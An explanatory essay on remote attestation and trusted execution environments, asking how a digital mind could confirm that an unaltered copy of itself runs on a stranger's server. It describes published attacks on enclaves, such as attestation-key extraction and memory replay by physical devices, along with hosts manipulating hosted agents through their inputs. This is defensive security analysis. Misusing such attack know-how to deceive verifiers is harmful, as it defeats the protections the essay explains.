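# Remote attestation and trusted execution environments for hosted digital minds

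## The question and what a good answer depends on

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone far away which program it has loaded. The proof comes from a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a region of the computer that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. The main designs are Intel SGX, Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA. SGX shields part of a single program, while the other three shield a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Companies use enclaves to process sensitive data on rented servers. Digital minds are minds that run as software, whether they emulate a human brain or were artificial from the start. Enclaves also bear on the question of how such a mind could know what happens to it on somebody else's computer.

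Suppose a digital mind sends a copy of itself to a machine owned by a stranger, who reports that the copy is running. The original wants to know whether the machine is running that copy unaltered, but it cannot inspect the machine directly. The host, meaning whoever runs the machine, controls its operating system, firmware and physical hardware, and every message from the copy passes through these. A host who had edited the copy or replaced it with an imitation could send the same report.

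The worry behind the question is an old one in writing about uploaded minds. *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), a blog post by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, opens with the worry that digital people who don't control their hardware have no defence against someone who gets their code and runs "tons of copies in horrible conditions". He points to "Lena", a short story by qntm in which people copy the first digital snapshot of a human brain and put the copies to work. Christiano wants digital people to control their own surroundings and sensations, and he wants nobody to be able to rewind or duplicate them without permission. Ideally, each would live in a private virtual home, decide whether and how to hear from outsiders, and be able to pause for as long as they like. He proposes encrypting the running mind, which for now would take far more computing power than is feasible.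 Enclaves need much less computing power and already exist.

The host in such a story could be merely indifferent and trying to save on electricity, and the original would still have a reason to ask. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with spare hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and can replace a deleted mind at once with a fully formed copy of a newer edition. They expect economic pressure to push towards frequent erasure of minds that earn less than their replacements would. Computer security also matters for policy on the technology itself. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively favour developing brain emulation in the open, but only if people can secure the machines that run it. If computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they think openness may make things worse.

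### Some terms from computing and cryptography

An operating system divides a computer's processor time and memory among the programs that run on it. A hypervisor works one level below, dividing one physical machine among several operating systems, each in its own virtual machine. Both have more privilege than the software they manage. On an ordinary server, the person who controls the hypervisor can pause a virtual machine, save its memory to a file, edit the file and start two machines from it. If the virtual machine hosts a mind, that person can copy or alter the mind, because it is held in that memory.

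An encryption key is a string of bits used to make data unreadable to anyone without the matching key. Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Asymmetric encryption uses a pair of keys, so that anyone can encrypt with the public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Asymmetric encryption is slow, so people combine the two methods, as Costan and Devadas describe in *Intel SGX Explained* (2016). The sender encrypts the data with a fresh symmetric key, then encrypts that short key with the receiver's public key. Something as large as a mind would have to be sent this way.

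A hash function takes an input of any size and produces a short output of fixed length, called a hash, which is commonly 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can construct an input to fit a given hash. So a mind of any size can be identified by a hash that fits on one line, and changing a single bit of the mind changes the hash, for all practical purposes.

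A digital signature uses a key pair the other way round. The signer applies the private key to a message, or in practice to its hash, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not when. A recording of an old signed message would also pass, so the person asking usually sends a nonce, a random number used once, along with the question and accepts only an answer that contains it. This shows that the answer was signed after the question was sent, a property engineers call freshness.

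A public key is of little use to someone who does not know whose it is. A certificate, which Costan and Devadas compare to an identity card, is an authority's signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain holder. That authority may hold a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root, forming a certificate chain. The checker must already have obtained the root's public key by some safe route. For enclaves, the root belongs to the chip maker. Trust in every certificate in the chain depends on trust in the root, so a thief with the root's private key could certify anything.

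### What an enclave is for

Costan and Devadas call the underlying problem secure remote computation, which means running software on a computer that an untrusted party owns and maintains, with some guarantee that the owner neither reads nor corrupts it. In 2016 they judged the general problem unsolved. Computing directly on encrypted data worked for only a limited family of computations and was impractically slow. An enclave avoids this difficulty by having the customer trust the company that made the processor instead of the machine's owner.

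Unusually, the design keeps secrets from the machine's owner. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines an enclave by three properties: unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use, cannot add to, remove or alter that data, and cannot add to, remove or alter the code. It counts as unauthorised the host's operating system and hypervisor, its administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access. The processor usually encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns, using a key that no software on the machine can access.

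The processor also hashes the code, data and settings initially loaded into the enclave. This hash is called the measurement. On request, the hardware signs the measurement and a little extra data with a secret attestation key that the chip maker vouches for. The signed result is called a quote. A verifier checks the quote and decides whether to trust the enclave.

These are aims, and their limits matter for a mind running on someone else's machine. The consortium aims to make attacks not "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that there is no absolute security. Its scope excludes attackers who scrape chips open or tamper with them at the factory. The consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that the technology does not stop all physical attacks and depends partly on the physical security of the data centre. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential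 Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets altogether.

ANSSI distinguishes four attackers: another customer on the same server, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. In the running case, the stranger is the administrator and also has physical access. ANSSI considers enclaves not secure enough against an administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and it advises customers worried about such attacks to find a provider they trust or to use their own hardware under physical protection. A company can often follow this advice, but the original has already sent its copy to a stranger, so it needs more protection than the vendors claim to offer.

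### The argument in six premises

If the stranger's machine returns a quote whose signature, certificate chain and measurement all check out, the reader still needs an argument with six premises to conclude that "my copy, unaltered, is what runs there".

1. The reference measurement, the hash that the verifier expects to see, picks out the mind.
2. Only genuine hardware can sign a quote.
3. That hardware signs only for what it loaded.
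4. What it loaded then runs with nobody reading or altering it.
5. Nobody has rolled it back to an earlier state or duplicated it.
6. The verifier is talking to that very machine.

The conclusion needs all six, and one can see this by letting each fail while the rest hold.

The Confidential Computing Consortium describes data centres where many identical virtual machines receive their work only after launch, so they all produce the same measurement. If the original's copy is loaded into such a machine, a match with the reference measurement proves that the right container is running, but not which mind, if any, is in it.

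If premise 2 fails, the host does not need an enclave. It can use a stolen attestation key to produce a valid quote on an ordinary laptop, and run the copy unprotected or run something else. ANSSI notes that secret keys have leaked in the past. Premise 3 can fail even if the key never leaves the chip. If the host can make genuine hardware record one program's hash while another program runs, the hardware will sign a false statement.

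Premise 4 is about what happens after launch. Measurements mostly describe the state at launch, and the Confidential Computing Consortium says attestation will not detect a successful exploit after that. Although the question was whether the copy is unaltered, reading its memory matters as much as altering it, because the original recognises the copy over a network by a secret key held in that memory. A host who reads the key can answer in the copy's name, and from then on the original cannot tell whether it is talking to its copy.

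Rollback and duplication pose a different problem, because everything in the quote can be true. A host who starts the same enclave program twice gets two accurate quotes. Christiano imagines an attacker who saves a snapshot of him and tries a billion different inputs on it until one draws the response the attacker wants. Each run correctly executes an unaltered mind. The original corresponds with one of them and never learns of the others.

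The verifier also needs to know which machine produced the quote. A nonce prevents the host from reusing an old quote, but the host can still forward the verifier's challenge to a second machine with a genuine enclave and pass the answer back. The copy may then be running faithfully in the custody of somebody the original never chose, who may own a well-equipped hardware laboratory.

If a premise fails, the original loses its reason for thinking that nobody has harmed the copy, though the failure does not show that anyone has. The six premises are not independent, because once a host can forge quotes, the quote no longer supports anything in premises 3 to 6. If each premise has a one in a hundred chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is between one and six in a hundred, depending on how much the failures overlap. A quote also describes only one moment, whereas premises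 4 and 5 have to stay true for as long as the copy runs.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

"Safe on the stranger's machine" can mean several kinds of protection, and enclaves provide some better than others. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Anders Sandberg as writing that anybody with access to the system can erase or change emulated minds, and can copy them illicitly without detection. Security engineers have a term for protection against each of these threats. Integrity means that nobody has changed the hosted mind. Confidentiality means that nobody can read it, and so nobody can take a usable copy elsewhere. Availability means that it keeps running.

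A host can breach a mind's confidentiality without breaching its integrity, or the reverse. A host who reads a copy's memory without changing it leaves that copy's integrity intact, but can still start a second copy on an unprotected computer, where no enclave guarantees apply. A host who sees only encrypted memory may still be able to overwrite it blindly and damage a mind without learning anything about it.

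Confidentiality also limits how the mind can be sent to the host. Costan and Devadas note that untrusted system software loads an enclave's initial contents and can therefore read them. If the mind were part of that initial load, the host would have a readable copy before the protection began. So the mind has to arrive encrypted, and the key can be sent only after someone has checked an attestation quote from the small program that will receive the key.

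No enclave guarantees availability, meaning that the code inside will keep running. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists attacks on availability as something current hardware does not address. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, explains that the host keeps full control of the guest's processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can deny them at any moment. *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani and colleagues, compares the threat models of Intel TDX, AMD SEV and Arm CCA and marks denial of service against the guest as out of scope for all three. It is hard to see how a chip could prevent this, since the host can always cut the power. The host can also give the copy so little processor time that only a second passes for it in each hour outside, or cut it off from the network and leave it running alone. Christiano's encrypted home has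 the same gap, because a malicious operator can still kill him early even if his cryptography works perfectly.

How much this matters depends partly on what other hosts and copies exist. Chomanski borrows a definition on which one party is vulnerable to another if it needs something, can get it only from the other, and the other may withhold it at will. He treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, which falls with more independent suppliers or tighter limits on each supplier's discretion. A working enclave limits what the host can do with the copy, but the host can still refuse to run it. The original's best protection against refusal is to have other hosts to turn to, though each extra host adds a risk to confidentiality because it is another stranger's machine on which all six premises have to hold. The original also survives a refusal, but this may be little comfort to the hosted copy,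 which loses whatever it has experienced since it arrived. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

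## How a machine proves what it is running

Every enclave design produces its proof through roughly the same exchange. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives names to the parties. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, but it is informational and not binding.

The attester is the machine under examination. It produces evidence about itself, which for an enclave is the quote. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to send a secret. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware that measures and signs, and a reference value provider supplies the measurement that the verifier should expect. One party may take several roles. For now, we assume that the original is the verifier, relying party and reference value provider, and that the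 stranger's machine is the attester.

One of their example uses is similar to the running case. A manufacturer sells devices that run a machine-learning model and does not want anyone, including the customer, to see the model's details. Each device stores the model encrypted. A protected part of the device attests to the manufacturer's server, which sends the decryption key only if the result is satisfactory. The original wants the same arrangement, with a copy of itself in place of the model.

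### From launch to key release

The exchange begins before the verifier has sent anything, while the host is loading the enclave. The host chooses what to load, and the hardware hashes it on the way in. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's chips do this for a virtual machine, whose initial memory arrives in pages of 4 kilobytes. The chip keeps a running hash, D, and updates it for every page:

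new D = SHA-384(old D, SHA-384(page contents), page address, page type, access permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 384-bit output. The value of D after the last page is the measurement. Since each value of D is an input to the next, the measurement changes if the host alters one byte, puts a page at a different address or loads the same pages in a different order.

Under measured boot, the machine starts whatever program the host gives it and records the program's hash. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) contrasts this with secure boot, where the machine halts if any component fails a signature check. If nobody compares the recorded hash with the expected value, an altered program can run unnoticed under measured boot.

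Next, the verifier sends its nonce. A timestamp could also show that a quote is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many enclaves must rely on an outside clock, which the host could set to any time. They add that a nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and that the values inside the quote may be much older. For example, a quote signed this morning may contain the measurement of a launch from last year.

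The enclave then requests a quote from the component that holds the attestation key and passes it the nonce to include. Both TDX and SEV-SNP reserve 64 bytes of the quote for data chosen by the enclave's software, and anything longer goes in as a hash. This field matters as much as the measurement because the enclave can use it to tie its own cryptographic key to the quote.

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) divides the verifier's work into parsing the quote, checking it against the chip maker's endorsements and comparing its contents with reference values. The endorsements are the certificates linking the quote's signature to the chip maker's root certificate. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root certificate, because somebody who controls the network could supply a false root and a matching false chain. A verifier should also check the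 chip maker's list of revoked certificates and set a minimum firmware version, since older firmware may have vulnerabilities that attackers already know about.

A quote that passes these checks came from genuine hardware, but genuine hardware will measure and sign a malicious program just as it would a harmless one. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) reviewed Intel TDX for Google in collaboration with Intel. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, they point out that Intel certifies only that a genuine platform produced the quote, so customers have to judge its contents by their own policy.

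The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value it computed beforehand from the same files. This works only if everyone who builds the program gets exactly the same bytes. A compiler that writes the date into its output is enough to make the values differ. The verifier also checks the settings, because a virtual machine in debug mode, for instance, lets the host read its memory.

If everything matches, the relying party sends the secret, normally a decryption key. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* describes the same order, with attestation first, then an encrypted channel into the enclave, then the secrets.

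### Intel SGX

An SGX enclave, which is part of an ordinary program, cannot sign a quote on its own. The processor gives it a short report that contains its measurement and that only another enclave on the same machine can check. The enclave passes this report to the quoting enclave, a program that normally comes from Intel. The quoting enclave checks the report and signs it with the attestation key, producing a quote that anyone can check.

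The quoting enclave generates the attestation key itself, so a verifier needs a reason to accept that key. To provide one, another Intel program, the provisioning certification enclave, signs the public half of the attestation key with the provisioning certification key (PCK). Only enclaves signed by Intel can use the PCK, which is specific to one processor, or one multiprocessor server, and to its current security version. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK that chains up to Intel's root certificate.

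*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains how Intel can certify a key inside somebody else's machine. Each processor leaves the factory with a root secret in its fuses, and Intel keeps a copy, so the processor and Intel can both compute the provisioning key. Processors that share a server generate a shared root secret at random during first setup, and the machine must then be registered with Intel before Intel can certify it.

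All SGX quotes from a machine depend on one provisioning key. Anyone who extracts it can certify their own attestation keys and use them to sign any quote they like on any computer, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues did in *TEE.fail*.

Intel has discontinued SGX on consumer processors, as Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor*. It still offers SGX on its Xeon server processors, where enclaves can be much larger.

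### Intel TDX

Because TDX protects a whole virtual machine, the original's copy could run its own operating system. Intel places trusted software, called the TDX module, between the host's hypervisor and the protected virtual machines. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), Intel signs this module, which runs in its own processor mode. The hypervisor can use the module only through a fixed set of calls.

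Swidowski and colleagues trace the calls that build a protected virtual machine. After the hypervisor's first call, the module sets up the machine's records and loads an encryption key for it into the memory hardware. The hypervisor then adds virtual processors and pages of memory, and calls the module to extend the measurement with the contents of those pages. The host supplies everything that goes into the machine, but a last call finalizes the launch measurement before any of the machine's software can run.

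*SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this launch measurement, which covers the firmware and initial configuration, from four runtime registers that software inside the virtual machine fills in afterwards. Software can change a runtime register only by extending it, which replaces the old value R with a hash of R and the new item. Later software therefore cannot erase the trace of what loaded earlier.

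The four registers typically hold measurements of firmware settings, operating system code, start-up options and whatever applications record while running. A program that had just decrypted a mind could record the mind's hash in the last one. But each layer of software has to measure the next one correctly before handing over control, so a verifier can trust the runtime registers only if the launch measurement matches the expected value.

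The verifier also has to trust the TDX module, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists a measurement of the module among the fields of a TDX quote. Swidowski and colleagues count 34,862 lines of code that Intel added to the module for version 1.5, which lets a cloud company move a running virtual machine between servers and lets one protected machine contain others.

TDX relies on SGX to sign its quotes. The TDX module produces a report, and an SGX quoting enclave checks that the report came from the same machine before signing it. The certificates for both designs depend on the same provisioning key, so anyone who holds that key can forge quotes for both.

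Large cloud companies rent out confidential virtual machines based on TDX and SEV-SNP. Eisoldt and colleagues examined the leading offers and found that every major provider kept control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust. A stranger hosting a copy of a mind might well prefer to keep the same control, so the original mind would have to insist on choosing the firmware and operating system itself.

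### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD uses a small separate co-processor, the AMD Secure Processor, to compute the launch measurement and sign the quote, which AMD calls an attestation report. The co-processor sits on the same piece of silicon as the main cores, but it runs its own firmware and starts before they do. It also generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it straight into the memory controller, so software on the main cores never handles the key. AMD designed the signing key to stay inside the chip, whereas SGX and TDX, as Sakurai notes, hold their attestation keys in main memory, where someone with a device attached to the memory wiring may be able to extract them.

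The co-processor computes that signing key from secrets in the chip's fuses and the version numbers of its firmware. A firmware update therefore changes the key, and nobody can work out the new key from the old one. A verifier that requires the newer version can reject quotes signed under firmware with known flaws. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of each chip. Some cloud companies do not want to reveal which chip a customer is using, so AMD also offers them a signing key that identifies the company instead.

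Eisoldt and colleagues note that a SEV-SNP launch measurement typically includes only the virtual machine's firmware. The hypervisor can extend the measurement by placing hashes of the operating system's kernel and start-up files in a table inside the firmware before launch. The firmware later checks the files against this table. Anything the machine reads from disk or downloads after starting up remains outside the measurement.

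AMD also has an optional mechanism that stops a wrong launch instead of just recording it. The original could sign an "identity block" containing the expected measurement and give it to the host. At the end of loading, the co-processor compares the expected measurement with the actual one, and if they differ, the virtual machine never runs. A dishonest host can leave the block out, so the original still has to check the quote, which shows whose identity block the launch used.

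Encryption alone would not protect the virtual machine's memory, because the hypervisor decides which physical page lies behind each address the virtual machine uses. It could swap one encrypted page for another without being able to read either. AMD addresses this with the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address at which the page should appear and whether the virtual machine has accepted it.

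Asad and colleagues walk through an attempted swap. Suppose the copy has stored data at address A, on physical page X, and the host wants the copy to read page Y instead. The host has to enter Y in the table for address A, and the hardware marks every new entry as not yet accepted. When the copy next reads from A, the hardware finds an unaccepted page and raises an error inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine's software had already accepted a page for that address, so it can tell that the host has changed something. It should then shut down. If it accepted the new page instead, the host could switch between X and Y from then on. The scheme also assumes that the host cannot corrupt the table, which attackers have sometimes managed to do.

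AMD has sold SEV-SNP in several generations of its EPYC server processors.

### Arm CCA

Arm calls its protected virtual machines realms. In *Confidential Computing on Arm*, Mordaunt (2026) explains that older Arm processors divided software between two "worlds", one for ordinary programs and one for a few sensitive services, usually the platform vendor's. This design could not accommodate many customers who trust neither each other nor the host. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds a world for realms and a root world for the monitor, a small program that switches between the other worlds.

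A table assigns every page of physical memory to one of the four worlds, and only the monitor can change the table. The hardware checks it on every memory access, including those by devices such as network cards. If a hypervisor maps a realm's page into its own memory, it still cannot read the page. A second trusted program, the Realm Management Monitor, creates and manages realms at the host's request, much as the TDX module does for Intel's protected machines.

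A CCA quote has two parts. The platform token describes the chip and its firmware, and Sakurai explains that it includes an identifier unique to the chip. The realm token contains the realm's measurement.

CCA is the hardest of the four designs to buy. WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* reported at the launch of the first specification that Arm expected production-ready chips in two to three years. In September 2026 Sakurai still found no production hardware to test on and used a software emulation. However, Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its Cobalt 200 server processor implements CCA, and it opened an early preview of virtual machines on that processor in June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). The original needs a quote for a realm, and renting an ordinary virtual machine on such a chip does not provide one.

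### What memory encryption no longer covers

The first version of SGX used a method of memory encryption that later server designs dropped, which matters to anyone whose host can physically open the machine.

Early SGX kept a counter for each block of memory and increased it with every write. The processor used the counter in encryption, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext (encrypted data). It also stored a check value computed from the block and its counter. Most counters sat in ordinary memory, so a host could have restored old counters along with old data. To prevent this, SGX used an integrity tree, in which a second layer of counters protected the first, a third protected the second, and so on up to a few counters inside the processor.

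The tree slowed memory down because checking one block could mean fetching several layers of counters. Johnson and colleagues at Intel write that each added layer multiplied the amount of protected memory by eight. Meanwhile, customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves. Chuang and colleagues report that protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of 2,048, which would have taken four more layers. Intel dropped both the tree and the changing counter on its servers, and SEV-SNP has neither.

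In these server designs, the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data. Suppose one block of the copy's memory records whether it agrees to a task, and the copy agrees, then refuses, then agrees again. The ciphertexts below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Write | Data | Ciphertext on a server | Ciphertext on early SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 7c1e | 52fa |
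| 2 | no | b09d | e813 |
| 3 | yes | 7c1e | 0d67 |

Anyone watching the server's memory sees 7c1e reappear and can tell, without decrypting anything, that the copy has returned to its first answer. If they find out what 7c1e stands for, they can recognise that answer whenever it appears at that address.

They can also interfere by saving 7c1e after the first write and putting it back after the second. The processor then decrypts it to a valid "yes", and the copy's refusal is lost. On early SGX, the check would have failed because the old block would not have matched the current counter. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook that has no page numbers or dates. They exploited this lack of freshness with a small circuit that discards chosen writes, so the old data stay in place.

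The server designs do try to stop software from doing these things. AMD's page-ownership table blocks the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's pages, and AMD's newer processors can also hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor. Intel uses a spare bit in the memory's error-correction data to mark blocks that belong to SGX, and checks at start-up that no two protected addresses lead to the same place in memory.

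A device on the wires between processor and memory bypasses these defences. Johnson and colleagues say in their own comparison that server SGX still protects against software that alters or replays memory, but not against hardware that does so. They claim confidentiality against hardware only where the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the data are changing. A stranger who owns the machine can look at the ciphertext as often as they like. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption in current processors with an update, so existing machines cannot be repaired that way.

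### The running case, message by message

The original can now send its copy to the stranger. It first chooses a loader, a small program that only receives a key, decrypts a mind and starts it. It works out the loader's reference measurement, M. It gives the copy a new secret signing key and keeps the matching public key so it can recognise the copy later. Then it encrypts the copy with a random symmetric key, K, using a method that reveals any tampering during decryption.

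1. The original sends the host the loader and the encrypted copy. The host can store the encrypted copy and see how large it is, but cannot read it.
2. The host starts the loader in an enclave, and the hardware measures it. The original sends the loader a nonce, N.
3. The loader generates a fresh key pair inside the enclave. It hashes N together with the new public key and requests a quote containing that hash.
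4. The loader sends the original the quote, the public key and the certificates.
5. The original checks the signature, the certificate chain, the firmware version and the settings. It checks that the measurement equals M. It then hashes N and the public key for itself and compares the result with the hash in the quote.
6. If everything matches, the original encrypts K with the loader's public key and sends it.
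7. The loader recovers K with its private key, decrypts the copy and starts it. The original sends a second nonce, and the copy signs it with the secret key that travelled inside the encrypted package.

All of these messages pass through the host, which can delay or discard them but must not be able to impersonate the loader. The loader therefore includes a hash of its public key in the quote, and the original stops at step 5 if the key it receives does not match. Without the hash, the host could forward a genuine quote with its own public key attached. The original would encrypt K with that key, and the host could then decrypt the mind on any computer.

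The nonce stops the host from reusing a quote from an earlier run of the loader. Reuse would be dangerous if the host had since extracted that run's private key, perhaps through a flaw that the chip maker has already fixed.

M identifies only the loader, so encryption under K protects the mind's contents in transit. If the host alters the package or replaces it with another mind, decryption fails. The host could still start a second loader and give it a different mind with a different key, but that mind would lack the secret signing key, so it could not answer the second nonce in step 7.

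Restarting the machine erases the enclave's memory, including the loader's private key. The original then has to repeat the exchange before the copy can run again, unless the loader has saved K in a form that only the same program on the same machine can decrypt.

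## What counts as an unmodified copy of a mind

When the loader starts the copy, the original knows that the stranger's machine holds exactly the bytes it sent. Those bytes change as soon as the copy begins to think. Premise 1, that the reference measurement identifies the mind, therefore needs an account of how a mind can change and still count as unmodified.

A hash can show that a copy of a mind has changed, but not by how much. In the usual encoding of text, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, yet their SHA-256 hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3, and nobody could tell from the hashes that the words are nearly the same. Running a mind changes far more than one bit, so if the copy's hash still matched the reference an hour later, the host could not have been running it.

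Ordinary software also changes as it runs, so engineers measure it only at launch. A bank's database changes with every payment, and nobody expects its contents to match a published hash. Customers could check the bank's program once and then rely on it to handle payments properly.

### The argument by induction

The same approach works for a mind if we separate its state from the program that runs it. Let s₀ be the state in which the original encrypted its copy. Let F be the program that takes the current state and the latest input and computes the next state. The inputs x₁, x₂ and so on are everything that reaches the mind from outside, such as messages, images and the time of day. Then

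sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ, xₙ₊₁)

and the argument runs as follows.

1. The copy started in state s₀. The original knows this because the loader's measurement matched, the loader rejects altered packages, and the copy answered with its secret signing key.
2. The enclave runs F, which arrived in the measured software or in the encrypted package, so the same checks cover it.
3. If the enclave holds, only F changes the state.
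4. So if the copy is now in the state that the mind would have reached from s₀ given the inputs so far, the same will be true after the next input.

By induction, every later state is one the mind would have reached given those inputs, so "unmodified" now describes the copy's history instead of its contents.

This makes premise 1 depend on premise 4. The attestation quote supports lines 1 and 2 at launch, but line 3 must hold at every step while the copy runs. One violation invalidates every later state, because nobody checks those states against a reference.

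F also has to include everything in the enclave that can write to the mind's memory, down to the operating system. If the measured software lets administrators log in remotely, the host's commands are inputs to F, which executes them. The host could then edit the copy at will, and every step of the argument would still be true.

All of this relies on load-time attestation, in which the hardware measures software once, as it loads. Run-time attestation would check it again while it runs. TDX's runtime registers do this only partly, since they record what the software reports having loaded and not what has happened to it since. If F has a bug, a malformed message could make it overwrite some of its own instructions, and the enclave would keep executing the altered program under the old measurement. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) accepts this limit for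 Omega, a platform for running AI agents in enclaves. It assumes that a component behaves as measured once Omega has checked it, and does not try to defend against the component's later compromise.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent whose every step outsiders can check. The agent is a neural network with only 416 weights, all computed from its private key. Suzuki put a hash of the weights on a public blockchain when the agent started. For each later step, the agent must supply a cryptographic proof that its weights still match that hash, and the blockchain's computers reject the step if the proof fails. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test network without a rejected step, and the test network rejected weights that Suzuki deliberately substituted. The proofs serve the purpose of line 3 without an enclave. However, the host can still halt or seize the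 agent, and because its weights never change, the agent cannot learn by adjusting them as a mind would.

### Updates and specifications

A planned software update breaks the induction because the state carries over but a new program, G, replaces F. G has a different measurement, so a verifier that has only the old reference value will reject it. If the loader saved the decryption key so that only the same program can read it, an updated loader cannot read it. The original could inspect G beforehand and sign its measurement, and the old program could then hand the state over only to a program with a signed measurement. Somebody still has to judge whether G is acceptable, and the original may not want to do this for every small repair.

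In *Trust and Verify*, Birgersson, Artho and Balliu avoid repeated inspections by attesting a specification instead of exact code. The measured part of their TRUVALT system contains the specification, which states what each function must achieve, and Dafny, a tool that tries to prove that code meets it. The code arrives later, as data. Dafny checks it inside the enclave, and TRUVALT runs it only if the proof succeeds, so developers can replace the code without changing the measurement.

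The specification for sorting requires the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input. TRUVALT accepted one sorting method and later a much faster one under this specification. It rejected a vote-counting function after the researchers changed "more than half" to "at least half". The accepted functions took about 50% longer to run inside the enclave than outside. Proving them correct took about 90 times longer inside, which the researchers attributed to Dafny needing more memory than the enclave could hold.

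A specification for a simulated brain could require each new version of the simulator to compute the same next state as the old one for every state and input. Programmers could then make the simulator faster without asking the original mind to approve each version. Larger changes are harder to specify. An update that improves the mind's memory or cures a simulated illness is meant to change what the mind becomes, and nobody knows how to write "still the same person" as a condition that a program verifier such as Dafny could check.

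People can also misread a specification. Birgersson and colleagues point out that Dafny uses stated preconditions in its proofs but does not enforce them in the code it exports. A user who read "requires at least 200 participants" might wrongly assume that the program would not run with fewer.

### Bad files and inexact arithmetic

Suppose the copy keeps its older memories in a file on the host's disk, and the program fetches this file after launch. The measurement does not cover the file, and a failing disk or a malicious host changes it.

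If the designers treated the memory file as part of s₀, line 1 is false and the argument correctly fails. If they treated it as an input, the argument succeeds, but its conclusion is worthless because the copy is what the mind would have become after absorbing false memories. So F has to treat stored memories as part of the mind and reject any file that fails a check. Omega similarly keeps its agents' long-term memory in cryptographically protected storage. A check on contents alone would still accept an old but genuine version of the file.

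Two identical copies of a simulated brain can compute slightly different next states from the same input, because computers round their results and the order of additions can therefore matter. In standard double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 when worked from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Many signals can reach one simulated neuron in the same time step, and the program's threads may add them in an order that depends on which thread finishes first.

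The induction still shows, but only shows, that the copy is in one of the states the mind could have reached. The original would probably not mind a few rounding differences, since biological brains are noisy too. But the original can no longer check the copy by repeating the computation elsewhere and comparing hashes. The host also controls when each thread runs, so it might have some influence over which of those states occurs.

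Designers can remove much of this variation. Suzuki's agent uses only integer arithmetic, so the same step gives identical bits on different machines. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a far larger simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, fixes in advance which thread updates which memory location. This was done for speed, because threads that never update the same location don't have to wait for each other, but it also makes results easier to reproduce.

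### Hostile experiences

The induction does not protect against a host who leaves the program alone but mistreats the copy through its inputs. The host could deliver forged letters from the original, cut off all other contact, or repeat one demand ten thousand times until the copy gives in. Each state still follows from the last by F, so the copy is unmodified. The original would have ended up the same way under the same treatment.

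In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction for AI agents. Their framework lets an outsider check that an output came from a particular agent, even when the host is malicious. They say this does not stop the host from biasing the agent's decisions, such as through timing or by suppressing messages. They call freedom from such influence "host-independent autonomy" and leave it to future work.

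A well-designed F would make some of this harder. It could refuse letters without the original's signature, and it could read websites over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave, so the host could not forge a page. But the host would still decide what gets through. It could pass on every genuine letter that contains bad news and drop the rest, giving the copy a false picture of the world even though everything it received was true.

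F could also keep a tamper-evident log, like the one Omega writes to link each of an agent's actions to the input and rules behind it. The original could then see what the copy had gone through. With exact arithmetic and a complete log, the original could also start again from s₀, feed in the same inputs and confirm the final state. This check takes only computing time for ordinary software, but for a mind it would mean putting another copy through everything the host did to the first.

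### What has to be inside the boundary: the TEE_HEE experiment

The induction covers only what runs inside the enclave. If part of the mind's thinking happens elsewhere, whoever runs that part can change the results before they come back as inputs. For an AI agent, Bodea and colleagues list the components as the language model, any add-on files that adjust it, the prompts, the outside tools, the stored memory and the graphics processor. Omega combines measurements of the relevant components into one identity for the agent. For a simulated brain, the list would include the simulator, the connections between neurons, the source of random numbers and probably the simulated body.

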